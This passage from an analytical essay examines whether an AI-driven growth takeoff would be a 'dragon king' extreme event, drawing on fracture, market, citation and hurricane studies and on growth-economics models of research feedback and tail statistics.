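and the bar breaks at t_c, when A reaches zero. Writing S for the stress turns the equation into dS/dt = S^(n+2)/F. This is the hyperbolic growth equation with β = n + 1, so the stress follows the same kind of curve as a hyperbolic takeoff. If n = 3, the bar still has half of its cross-section when only a sixteenth of its life remains. Nothing jumps along the way, and n and F never change.

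Real materials break less evenly. When researchers load a piece of rock or composite, small cracks open inside it, each giving off a burst of sound whose energy they can record. These energies follow a power law, but the final break releases far more energy than the largest crack before it, by orders of magnitude according to Sornette and Ouillon. The evidence is good because the experiment can be repeated. Sornette and Ouillon cite a review in which nearly all laboratory tests on rock ended in an extreme event the size of the whole sample. For earthquakes, which nobody can rerun, they found no irrefutable evidence of dragon kings.

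Sornette and Ouillon also describe rock experiments by Lei, who identified two routes to the final break. On one route, cracks appear at an accelerating rate until they join up across the sample, so the great event consists of many small ones merged. On the other, a fracture grows past a critical size, spreads from small flaws to larger ones and becomes hard to stop. The first route matters most for the question of smoothness, because the dragon king there is made up of ordinary events and differs from them only in that they have joined up.

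Dragon kings can also emerge gradually as the material changes. In a computer model by Amitrano, which Sornette and Ouillon summarise, rock with low internal friction deforms gradually. As friction rises, the rock becomes more brittle and abnormally large ruptures progressively appear. In all these cases, though, the researchers compare the energies of separate ruptures, so the dragon king is the break itself, not the accelerating damage that leads up to it.

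### Bubbles and crashes

Financial bubbles similarly have two stages of feedback. While the bubble grows, investors imitate one another and rising prices attract more buyers, so prices climb faster than exponentially. During the crash, falling prices trigger sales that push prices down further. Sornette gives the example of the Hong Kong stock index, which grew by an average of 13.8% a year over thirty years but never followed that average. It repeatedly accelerated and then fell, and eight times it lost more than 15% within three weeks of a peak.

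Sornette compares a market late in a bubble to a ruler balanced upright on a fingertip. A whiff of air may start the fall, but the ruler falls because its position is unstable. Similarly, news may set off a sudden crash, but the crash happens mainly because the market has become unstable over months or years.

In financial bubbles too, the dragon king is usually the crash at the end. Sornette compares the sizes of market falls and finds that two-thirds of the abnormally large ones were crashes that followed big bubbles. Sornette and Ouillon likewise describe the collapse of the oil price from July 2008 as "a dragon-king following an accelerating bubble". But Sornette stresses that a bubble may instead end in a plateau or a slow decline, so prices can accelerate without a crash following.

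Sornette also found dragon kings among runs of gains, or unbroken rises, in the share prices of 30 large American companies. This exception shows that the theory can apply to a rise, but it doesn't make bubbles themselves dragon kings, because a whole bubble usually contains many such runs.

### Papers that never stop being cited

Citations of scientific papers are a clearer case of growth that is itself the dragon king. In *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) counted the citations that 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s had received by July 2008. The average was 24. A power law fits 99.955% of the papers, but the 190 papers with more than 1,000 citations lie above it, and the gap widens as citations increase. They say this "runaway" group starts at 1,000 to 1,500 citations.

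They then followed all 40,195 physics papers published in 1984 year by year. The 89 papers that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986 had between 40 and 2,254 by 2008. For moderately cited papers, the number of citations in one year was a weak predictor of the number in the next, as would be expected if chance were the main influence. For papers with more than 1,000 citations, the correlation between one year and the next was above 0.9, so their growth was almost deterministic. Sornette and Ouillon consider this the mark of a dragon king, because power laws generally arise when the random part of growth outweighs the steady part, and in these papers the steady part dominates.

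Golosovsky and Solomon first tested whether accelerating growth alone could explain the runaways. They found that a paper's citation rate rises slightly faster than in proportion to the citations it already has, with an exponent between 1.2 and 1.28. This corresponds to a β of 0.2 to 0.28 in the growth equation, which would make growth hyperbolic if the pace k were constant. But k falls roughly as the inverse square of the paper's age, and they judged the resulting growth too slow to produce runaways. Their simulations produced a runaway group only when they included the correlation between years. So a positive β alone doesn't produce a runaway if k falls fast enough.

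However, the correlation is weak evidence of self-amplification. One of the runaway papers describes a method for calculating the properties of metals. If a fixed number of researchers needed that method every year, its citations would be steady without any feedback. Golosovsky and Solomon later attributed the runaways to nonlinear growth that feeds on itself, in *The transition towards immortality* (2013). *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers* (2014) describes the mechanism. Some authors find a paper directly, and others copy it from the reference lists of papers that cite it, so each direct citation starts a chain of indirect ones. These chains die out for an ordinary paper but grow for a much-cited one. An ordinary paper that gets enough extra citations by luck can cross into the much-cited group.

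The change from fading to growing citations is smooth, even though papers on either side of the threshold have very different futures. Golosovsky (2017), in *Power-law citation distributions are not scale-free*, measured how quickly interest in a paper fades and found that the rate falls steadily as the logarithm of its citations rises. For the least cited physics papers from 1984, the characteristic lifetime is 4.6 years. By Golosovsky's formula, it doubles to 9.2 years at about 28 citations. At 760 citations the rate of fading reaches zero, and above that it is negative, so citations keep growing. The threshold is 113 citations in economics and 55 in mathematics. In the twenty-fifth year after publication, 1% of the physics papers received 44% of the citations.

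### Hurricanes

A hurricane also grows continuously. Ordinary showers mostly release energy already stored in the air, but a hurricane draws heat and moisture from warm seawater, and its own winds speed up the transfer. This can keep it going for days or weeks. Other storms use similar mechanisms, but a hurricane's closed vortex makes the process far more effective. This fits the part of the dragon king definition that requires an amplifier not fully active in the other events.

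Peters, Christensen and Neelin (2012), in *Rainfall and Dragon-Kings*, looked for hurricanes in the statistics of rain. They measured how much water was falling per second from each connected area of rain in satellite images. These rates follow a power law over about three orders of magnitude, and then their frequency drops faster than the law predicts. There is no excess of very large events above the power law, so a researcher with only this distribution would find no dragon kings.

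Peters and colleagues could find the hurricanes only because they had another way to recognise them, from their shape, persistence and storm records. In the western Pacific, hurricanes made up about 7% of the 10,000 most powerful rain areas, 22% of the top 400, and seven of the top ten (with one storm counted twice). They are rare among ordinary rain events but dominate the extreme tail. Peters and colleagues call them "if not Dragon-Kings, at least Dragon Princes". Whether they count as dragon kings depends on which distribution one extrapolates.

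The hurricane case implies that a distinct mechanism might drive a takeoff even if the result does not look abnormally large beside other episodes of progress. Researchers would then need a way to identify the mechanism independently of size. In the hurricane case, the dragon king is also the whole storm, which needs no final explosion to qualify and may fade over the open sea.

### Coupling, heterogeneity and smooth change

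Sornette offers a general account of when dragon kings appear in systems whose parts slowly build up tension, release it on reaching a threshold, and pass some of it to their neighbours. Geological faults and nerve cells both behave roughly like this. The two properties that matter are coupling, which is how strongly one part's release pushes the others, and heterogeneity, which is how much the parts differ, for example in their natural rhythms. Sornette's phase diagram shows how the system behaves under each combination of the two. Li and colleagues describe the regimes in terms of the ratio between them.

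| Coupling relative to heterogeneity | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Low | The parts release their tension almost independently. |
| Intermediate | Releases spread in cascades of many sizes, which can follow a power law. |
| High | The cascades continue, but now and then nearly all the parts release together. These bursts are the dragon kings. |
| Very high | The parts stay synchronised, like fireflies that flash in unison. |

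Li and colleagues describe the dragon kings in the third row as failed attempts to become fully synchronised. When coupling is very high, every event involves the whole system, so no event stands out from the rest.

Sornette describes an experiment on epileptic seizures in rats that gives some support to the diagram. Osorio and colleagues gave the rats a drug that strengthens the coupling between nerve cells. In nine rats on low doses, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest doses they could tolerate, the power law was still there, but with an excess of very large seizures. The experiment varied coupling directly, which nobody can do with the Earth's crust, but it did not vary heterogeneity.

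A gradual increase in coupling can therefore move a system from one regime to another. Such transitions are the basis of Sornette's claim that most crises follow smooth changes in an underlying condition (a control variable).

Networks provide a simple example. Suppose people in a very large population form links at random. While they have fewer than one link each on average, every connected group contains only a tiny share of the population. Above one link, a giant group appears, and its share g of the population satisfies

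g = 1 − e^(−cg)

where c is the average number of links. At c = 1.1 the giant group contains about 18% of the population, at c = 1.5 about 58% and at c = 2 about 80%. Li and colleagues class such a giant cluster as a dragon king among the other clusters. Its share starts from zero and grows without a jump, so in this case both the cause and the dragon king itself are continuous.

These examples show that smooth change can be enough to cause a crisis, but not that it causes most crises, because Sornette selected them to illustrate the theory and did not count crises of each kind. Li and colleagues include external shocks among the mechanisms, such as the meteorite that struck 66 million years ago, although elsewhere they define dragon kings as events generated from within.

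The diagram is also hard to apply to AI. Coupling might mean how much progress on one research task speeds up progress on others, and heterogeneity might mean how much the tasks differ in how easily they can be automated. Hanson's economy of thousands of specialised parts would then have high heterogeneity, while Yudkowsky's self-improving system would have very strong coupling. But Sornette and Ouillon warn that researchers must first define both terms for each system, and that some systems may depend on other properties instead.

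### The run or its end

There are two ways to apply these cases to AI. The first treats the whole accelerating run as the dragon king. One would then compare the takeoff with earlier episodes of technological progress and ask whether it was driven by an amplifier that was weak or absent in those episodes. The second treats the run as only a precursor and the break that ends it as the dragon king. That break might be a loss of human control, a war or a collapse of investment in AI.

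Li and colleagues favour the second reading when they discuss positive feedback. They describe dragon kings as "the large final events of a non-sustainable dynamics", which replace the infinity in the equation. But the theory also allows the first reading. In *Super-extreme event's influence on a Weierstrass-Mandelbrot Continuous-Time Random Walk* (2010), Gubiec, Kutner and colleagues studied two kinds of dragon king in a single model of random movement: a steady drift that lasted far longer than any other, and a sudden shock. They inserted both by hand, so the model shows how each would affect the data, but not how either could arise. Sornette and Ouillon compare the long drift to the steady growth described in the runaway papers.

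The individual cases divide as follows:

| Case | What builds up | What the dragon king is | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture | Damage and stress | The final break | The end |
| Bubbles | Prices | The crash | The end |
| Citations | A paper's citations | The runaway paper | The run |
| Hurricanes | Wind, and energy drawn from the sea | The storm | The run |
| Giant cluster | Links between members | The largest group | The run |
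| Childbirth | Coupling between muscle fibres | Labour | The end |

The last case, also from Sornette and Ouillon, is childbirth. The muscle fibres of the uterus become more strongly coupled before the birth, until they all contract together in labour.

This division comes largely from what researchers choose to measure. Those who measure how large something has become, such as a paper's citations or a cluster's membership, find the dragon king in the growth, while those who measure separate releases, such as cracks or market falls, find it at the end. Both readings could therefore be right about the same takeoff. AI capability accumulates, so researchers studying it would look for a dragon king in its growth. Researchers studying AI accidents would compare a final catastrophe with smaller accidents and treat the growth in capability as background.

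The boundary between run and end also depends on how often people measure. The hyperbola with β = 1 whose first doubling lasts four years reaches eight times its starting level after seven years, one year before the blow-up. Someone who measures once a year would next see whatever had replaced the hyperbola. All the doublings after the third would fall between two measurements and look like a single break. Lei's first kind of rupture has the same ambiguity, since its great event consists of many small ones. Anyone who claims that a takeoff is a dragon king therefore needs to specify the quantity, the measurement interval and the smaller events used for comparison.

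The choice of reading matters most if a takeoff ends harmlessly. If the run is the dragon king, it remains one however it ends. Li and colleagues explicitly include "extraordinary opportunities on the upside", and Golosovsky and Solomon note that their runaways are important papers, unlike the catastrophes in other fields. Golosovsky and Solomon also expect these papers to be cited less eventually, as their results become common knowledge that no longer needs a citation. A takeoff could end similarly, with AI everywhere and no longer accelerating, and on this reading it would still have been a dragon king.

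If the dragon king is the event that ends the buildup, a takeoff that levels off accelerates without producing one, like a bubble that ends in a plateau. The final event can also be extreme without being a disaster, as in childbirth, so a rapid but safe change to a new way of running the economy might still qualify. Even a forecaster who extrapolated the whole acceleration correctly would not know from the curve which ending to expect.

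## Is AI-driven acceleration a new feedback or an old one resumed?

An AI takeoff would count as a dragon king only if it had an amplifier that was absent or only partly active in earlier growth. The obvious candidate is AI that does AI research. But people have always used technology to develop more technology, so this feedback may be less new than it looks.

### The research equation

Growth economists describe technological progress with the equation

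dA/dt = A^φ·L^λ

where A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If it is positive, earlier discoveries help on balance, and if it is negative, they mostly use up the easy ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the equation to a 1995 article by the economist Charles Jones.

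Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(φ−1)·L^λ. As long as φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless research labour grows too. Suppose the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate n. Technology then settles into exponential growth at a rate g at which the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder ideas, so that λ·n = (1 − φ)·g. This gives

g = r·n, with r = λ/(1 − φ).

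The ratio r measures the returns to research: how many times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4.8% a year at r = 1.2 and by 3.2% at r = 0.8. Both paths are exponential, and an observer could not tell from them that r = 1 is an important boundary.

It becomes one when AI does the research. Let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses computers. On a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The equation becomes

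dA/dt = k·A^(φ+λ)

which is the general growth equation with β = φ + λ − 1. Growth is hyperbolic when φ + λ > 1, and this is the same condition as r > 1. The table compares three cases with φ = 0.5, in which the first doubling after full automation takes one year.

| | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.4) | r = 1 (λ = 0.5) | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration exponent β | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second doubling | 12.9 months | 12 months | 11.2 months |
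| Time for ten doublings | 13.9 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, against the start | Half | The same | Double |
| Blow-up | Never | Never | After 14.9 years |

The second doublings differ by less than two months, so early measurements would hardly distinguish the cases. How sharply growth accelerates also depends on φ, not just r, because β = (1 − φ)(r − 1). With λ = 0.12 and φ = 0.9, r is again 1.2, but β is only 0.02.

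### When AI takes over gradually

If AI replaced every researcher overnight, the growth law would change overnight too. Gradual automation spreads the change out. Suppose that AI and human researchers are interchangeable and that AI supplies a share s of all research labour. When A rises by 1%, AI labour rises by 1% and total research labour by s%. The strength of the feedback is then

β = φ + λs − 1.

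With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, this exponent is −0.5 when people do all the work and −0.2 when AI does half. It reaches zero when AI does five-sixths of the work and 0.1 when AI does all of it. Growth continues in the early stages because the human workforce is still expanding. It begins to speed up as soon as AI contributes, because AI labour grows faster than human labour at r = 1.2. If s rises smoothly, the curve has no jump or kink, even though progress depends on hiring more people at the start and sustains itself by the end. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that the same growth law still holds.

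The amplifier is also partly active long before it dominates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two loops. In one, existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms. The first loop operates whoever does the research, but the second is weak while people do most of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that better computer chips have long helped engineers design chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that AI may be different because it takes over more and more of the research tasks, so each advance speeds up a larger part of the process than the last. This comes close to Sornette and Ouillon's definition of a dragon king, though nobody has specified how much weaker the earlier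 loops must be.

The assumption that people and AI are interchangeable is generous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, so cheap AI labour on some tasks can't make up for a shortage of people on the rest. Better software helps by making AI labour cheaper and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. If each 1% improvement in technology cuts that share by 0.5%, technology has to improve a hundredfold to cut it to a tenth of its starting value. The feedback therefore depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do new kinds of work, as well as how many copies developers can run.

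The time it takes to complete the loop also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time, meaning the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. But if improvements arrive only once per unit, A is 2 at that point, followed by 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely rapid, but A remains finite because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period. Reaching infinity requires a generation time that shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can currently take three months or more.

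*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a four-phase path plausible. Growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, becomes exponential again at machine speed once the generation time can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. On this path, the apparent hyperbola is a smooth transition from a slower exponential to a faster one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S-shape well before the singularity.

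### Erdil's and Davidson's models

In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil built a takeoff model on the assumption that AI might share its acceleration exponent, β, with human history. The exponent has no units, so it could be the same for any intelligent system that improves itself, whatever its speed. Erdil therefore took β from Roodman's fit to world output and estimated only the pace, k, from the AI industry, using about $50 billion of revenue in 2021 and $100 billion of investment. The estimated pace was roughly a hundred times that of human civilisation, so in this model a takeoff is the old feedback running much faster. If AI replaced human effort overnight and all world output went into improving it, the blow-up would follow in eight months, though Erdil doubted that anybody could spend so much usefully.

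A second version makes the transition gradual by letting the exponent rise over time. As AI learns to do more tasks, growth passes from diminishing returns to hyperbolic acceleration. In this version, world output typically grew by 30% to 70% in the last year before the singularity. Erdil gave a 75% chance that output would double in eight years before it doubled in two, but only a 50% chance of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. He hadn't expected the two probabilities to differ, and on a pure hyperbola they can't, because both conditions require β ≤ 2. They probably differ because the exponent rises, and the eight-year and two-year doublings come earlier, when the feedback is weaker.

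Erdil's dollar figures are now outdated, and they were doubtful even at the time. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost perhaps $20 million, while Erdil had allowed for up to $1 billion. The rising exponent is still relevant because it expresses the same idea as the formula for β above.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework models the transition in much more detail. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, most likely about ten thousand times. As AI crosses this gap, it attracts more investment and takes over more of the research on software and chips. Its abilities improve without a jump, but in the median simulation AI advances more in two years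 around 2040 than it would in decades at the old rate. Some of the inputs are out of date, such as the assumption that investors wouldn't fully recognize AI's potential until about 2034.

Davidson's later work with colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, is mostly narrower in scope. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts with AI that has already automated AI research, holds computing power constant, and simulates only the software feedback loop. The results depend on the initial speed-up in progress, the returns to software research, and how far software is from its limits. The paper explains that the 2023 framework also covers hardware, spending and partial automation. The newer models therefore describe the hyperbolic phase in more detail but cover less of how the world enters it.

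### Is r above 1?

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued from past data in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, so β = 0.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and the blow-up comes about two months later.

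These dates are very sensitive to β. On a hyperbola, a tenfold speed-up always takes nine-tenths of the time remaining before the blow-up. With β = 0.1 and the same first doubling, it takes five years.

The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also suspiciously high, since it means that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2.6. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Chan and colleagues suggest that because computing power grew along with the research workforce, some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. They also list reasons why the true r could be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill measured the workforce by counting the people who published papers in an area, which could bias the result either way.

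The 90% intervals for r in the three areas are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill describe the evidence as suggestive and call for experiments. Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

### The compute objection

Researchers need computing power, or compute, to run experiments. A software takeoff would multiply AI researchers while the number of computers stayed about the same. How much this limits research depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight in research and compute never grows. Unlimited labour then raises research output only fourfold at σ = 2/3, twofold at σ = 1/2, and hardly at all when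 σ is near zero. The ceiling disappears only when σ is 1 or more. Any such ceiling ends hyperbolic growth, whatever r was before. Once extra labour adds nothing, only A^φ is left in the equation, and growth slows if φ is below 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ with two models. In the first, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate on its own. The second accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, and there σ is close to zero. The estimates are inconclusive because data on research compute and wages were scarce and the two models give opposite answers. They do show that the objection depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest AI models.

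Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same computers could run more of them. This is true for experiments of a fixed size. But if software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can also train a model that is effectively twice as large, and an experiment that has to match its scale needs as much compute as before. Chan and colleagues accept this point for Whitfill and Wu's second model. Eth and Davidson's reply therefore holds only if researchers can learn from small models what works in large ones. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and AI might help them do it better, but nobody knows how well this will work.

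If compute turns out to be the limit, the feedback loop has to include chip factories, power stations and the rest of the economy that pays for them. Growth would then reinforce itself through more steps, and economic history offers more evidence about that longer loop.

### People and ideas

For most of history, research labour came from population growth. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. It also assumes that population expands until income per person returns to subsistence, so technology determines how many people can live. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is hyperbolic growth with β = 1.

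This loop was strong. If a third of output depends on land, which is fixed, income per person is proportional to A/p^(1/3), where p is the population. Income therefore stays constant if p rises with the cube of A, so doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people. Putting L ∝ A³ into the research equation gives accelerating growth whenever φ + 3λ > 1, that is, whenever r > 1/3. AI software on a fixed stock of computers needs r > 1. At r = 0.8, growth would have accelerated through human history but would slow down in the software loop. The comparison is rough because A is general productivity in one case and software efficiency in the other. The old loop was also far slower, since each cycle required people to have and raise children.

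Kremer's figures for modern times fit the prediction well. Between 1500 and 1960 the world's population rose 7.1-fold, and its annual growth rate rose 8.1-fold, from 0.25% to 2%. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison tests the mechanism separately from the shape of the global curve.

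Roodman extends the case by fitting a model to world output since 10,000 BCE. He estimates β = 0.55 with a standard error of only 0.05, and most of the observations fall near the middle of the range his model predicts. On his chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" around a straight line.

Growth, however, stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates this to the demographic transition around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Until then, more ideas had led to more output, more people and still more ideas. Afterwards, extra output no longer produced extra people, and with a workforce that grows independently of output, the research equation gives exponential growth. Income per person in the most advanced economies has indeed grown at a roughly steady 2% a year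 since about 1900. AI could restore this feedback, because extra output can be used to build more AI systems that do research.

This is the strongest argument that a takeoff would continue a trend, because one equation accounts for both thousands of years of acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Only the link from output to research labour changes. Roodman adds that the steady period is harder to explain, because constant growth almost never occurs in a standard growth model if every input depends on output. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. The last two centuries might therefore be a temporary departure from the long trend.

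### One curve or several?

Hanson, whose sequence of growth modes came up in the foom debate, fits the same history with separate exponentials. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, obtained these estimates from his preferred model:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
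| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so it should fit better even if the growth modes aren't real. Its six-year doubling time for industry also looks wrong. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, with no sign of a move towards six-year doublings.

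Hanson's mechanism is interesting, even if his numbers are doubtful. Many activities grow faster than the economy around them, and nearly all slow down when they reach its limits. Very occasionally, one transforms the economy so thoroughly that everything else begins to grow at its pace. Farming populations, for example, grew exponentially for several thousand years before farming dominated. If AI started a new growth mode that sped up growth as much as earlier ones did, Hanson's model implies that the economy would double every one to three weeks.

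In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support any of these curves. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but finds a one-off transition at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend. Different datasets can't confirm one another because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 book by McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Kremer used the same book, and the output series behind Hanson's modes used Kremer's populations, so bad data weaken Hanson's case as well as Kremer's.

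Kremer's own table looks less like a hyperbola in the ancient period. Between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, the population grew by only a quarter, but its growth rate rose more than sevenfold. From 5000 BCE to 1 CE, the population grew 34-fold, but its growth rate rose by only two-thirds. If these figures are at all reliable, they suggest a jump around the start of farming followed by steadier growth.

The ancient population estimates may be weak evidence of acceleration. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE could erase the ancient acceleration. Kremer's figure for that year is 170 million people, which implies that growth averaged 0.038% a year over the preceding 10,000 years and 0.061% over the following 1,500. If the population was 255 million instead, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed down.

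But Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer adjustable parameters and because growth has plainly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better. Several exponentials spliced together can fit noisy data very well even when the underlying process is continuous. In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested for β = 1, although any positive β would lead to a blow-up. That criticism is fair, but data too poor to support β = 1 are unlikely to establish β = 0.55 with much confidence. The economic record is good evidence that growth can accelerate dramatically, but much weaker evidence that a single law governed it for 10,000 years.

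### The last 150 years or the last 10,000

Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says we could call a hyperbola in world output continuous, because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. Martin reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new growth mode, which would appear as a sudden jump in AI's ability or in its rate of improvement, so a single hyperbolic mode counts as continuous however steep it becomes.

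This distinction leaves out the case where the growth law changes without a jump in the curve. Partial automation can change the law gradually, as the formula for β shows. Hanson's model contains a possible historical case, because its transition from farming to industry is so slow that industry overtakes farming only in 2020. The test for a dragon king's amplifier concerns only the growth law, so it doesn't depend on whether the curve jumps.

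The answer depends on which period we compare with. Over the last 150 years, research labour came from people, and richer societies didn't produce more of them. The feedback from technology to research labour was almost inactive, so an AI takeoff would be amplified in a way that modern growth isn't. The takeoff would then meet the second part of the dragon king definition, and anyone who extended the 2% trend would miss it.

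If Kremer and Roodman are right, a takeoff looks like an old feedback loop resuming when viewed over the last 10,000 years, because the loop was active for nearly all of that period, except since 1880. If Hanson or Garfinkel is right, even the long record contains a change of regime. The record is then a precedent for acceleration that surprised people, but it doesn't provide a single curve to extrapolate.

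Davidson gives more weight to the recent trend for near-term forecasts, because the data are better, and more to the long-run trend for distant ones. That is sensible for predicting output, but the cause of a takeoff also depends on the route the feedback takes. If AI raises output and the economy uses it to build more chips and more AI, the machines play the role that children played in Kremer's loop. If AI mainly rewrites its own software on existing computers, the feedback bypasses the wider economy, and the closest precedents, such as chips that help engineers design chips, are weak. The case for a new amplifier is therefore much stronger for a software takeoff than for one that runs through factories. Even for a takeoff through factories, forecasters could at best take the exponent from history. They would have to measure k from AI, because the pace of the old loop depended on how quickly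 people raise children.

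## Would a smooth takeoff lie beyond the normal tail?

A new amplifier meets only half of the definition of a dragon king. The event must also be too large to fit the distribution of comparable events, so whether a takeoff qualifies depends on what forecasters compare it with. Paris is compared with other French cities. A takeoff could be compared with single years of growth, doublings of world output, jumps in particular technologies, or whole episodes such as the industrial revolution.

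### Counting years

The simplest population consists of readings taken at regular intervals, such as world output measured every month. Suppose that all the readings follow one hyperbola from a starting level x0 to the blow-up date t_c. Rearranging the solution from the first section gives

1 − t/t_c = (x/x0)^(−β).

The left side is the share of the whole period that remains when the curve reaches x. Since the curve never falls, it stays above that level for all of the remaining time. Therefore

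share of time above a level X = (X/x0)^(−β).

This is a power-law tail with μ = β. Growth rates also have a power-law tail, but its exponent is 1 whatever the value of β. When the growth rate reaches y, the time left is 1/(βy), so the share of time spent above y is y0/y, where y0 is the starting rate.

A hyperbola with β = 1 that blows up after eight years gives 96 monthly readings, the last of them one month before the blow-up. The highest reading is 96 times the starting level, and the next three are 48, 32 and 24 times that level. City sizes roughly follow the same pattern in many countries. A statistician who plotted the readings against their rank, with both axes logarithmic and no knowledge of the dates, would see a straight line and no outliers, even among the largest readings. The gap between the top two is also ordinary, because half the time the largest of a set of random draws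 from a power law with μ = 1 is more than double the second largest.

The statistician would learn more from the dates. Every reading on the hyperbola is a record, whereas 96 random draws would contain only about five records. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) uses some of this information by comparing each new record with a curve fitted only to the values before it. Simulated draws from an unchanging power law never produced surprises as large as the four real black swans in that study. The study attributes such events to an abrupt change in the upper limit on size. A smooth hyperbola also keeps exceeding its old maximum, but without an abrupt change.

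Counting by time also hides a change in the growth law. Suppose a quantity starts at level 1, growing by 12.5% a year, with β = 0.5, so it would blow up in 16 years. After eight years it has reached level 4 and is growing by 25% a year. If β then rises to 1, neither the level nor the growth rate jumps, but the time left falls from eight years to four.

| Level | Time above it if β stays at 0.5 | Time above it if β rises to 1 at level 4 |
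|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 years | 4 years |
| 16 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 64 | 2 years | 3 months |
| 256 | 1 year | About 3 weeks |

Stronger feedback makes high readings rarer because the curve passes through the high levels quickly. The tail becomes steeper and bends down, whereas a dragon king should lie above the line. Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, call this kind of shortfall a "negative" dragon king. Growth rates show no excess either, since the time spent above any given rate over 25% is halved. As with the hurricanes hidden in rainfall statistics, a new mechanism can operate without producing an excess of large values.

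### Counting whole runs

Sornette found a similar problem in the stock market. The Dow Jones index had more than 28,000 daily changes from 1896 to 2000, and the extremes follow a power law with no sign of dragon kings, although the period includes the crashes of 1929 and 1987. He argues that a crash lasts several days, so daily data split it into smaller changes that don't stand out.

His example is a crash of three daily falls of 10% in a row. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in a thousand. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in 4 million years. But crashes of this size or larger have happened in markets around the world within a few decades. The calculation fails because one large loss during a crash makes another more likely.

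Sornette therefore counts drawdowns, total losses from a peak to the next low. About 99% of the Nasdaq's drawdowns fit a single distribution, whose tail is slightly fatter than an exponential. He rejects the hypothesis that the few others belong to it, at the 99.9% confidence level. According to Li and colleagues, extreme stock market drawdowns are 10 to 100 times as frequent as expected from the distribution of the rest.

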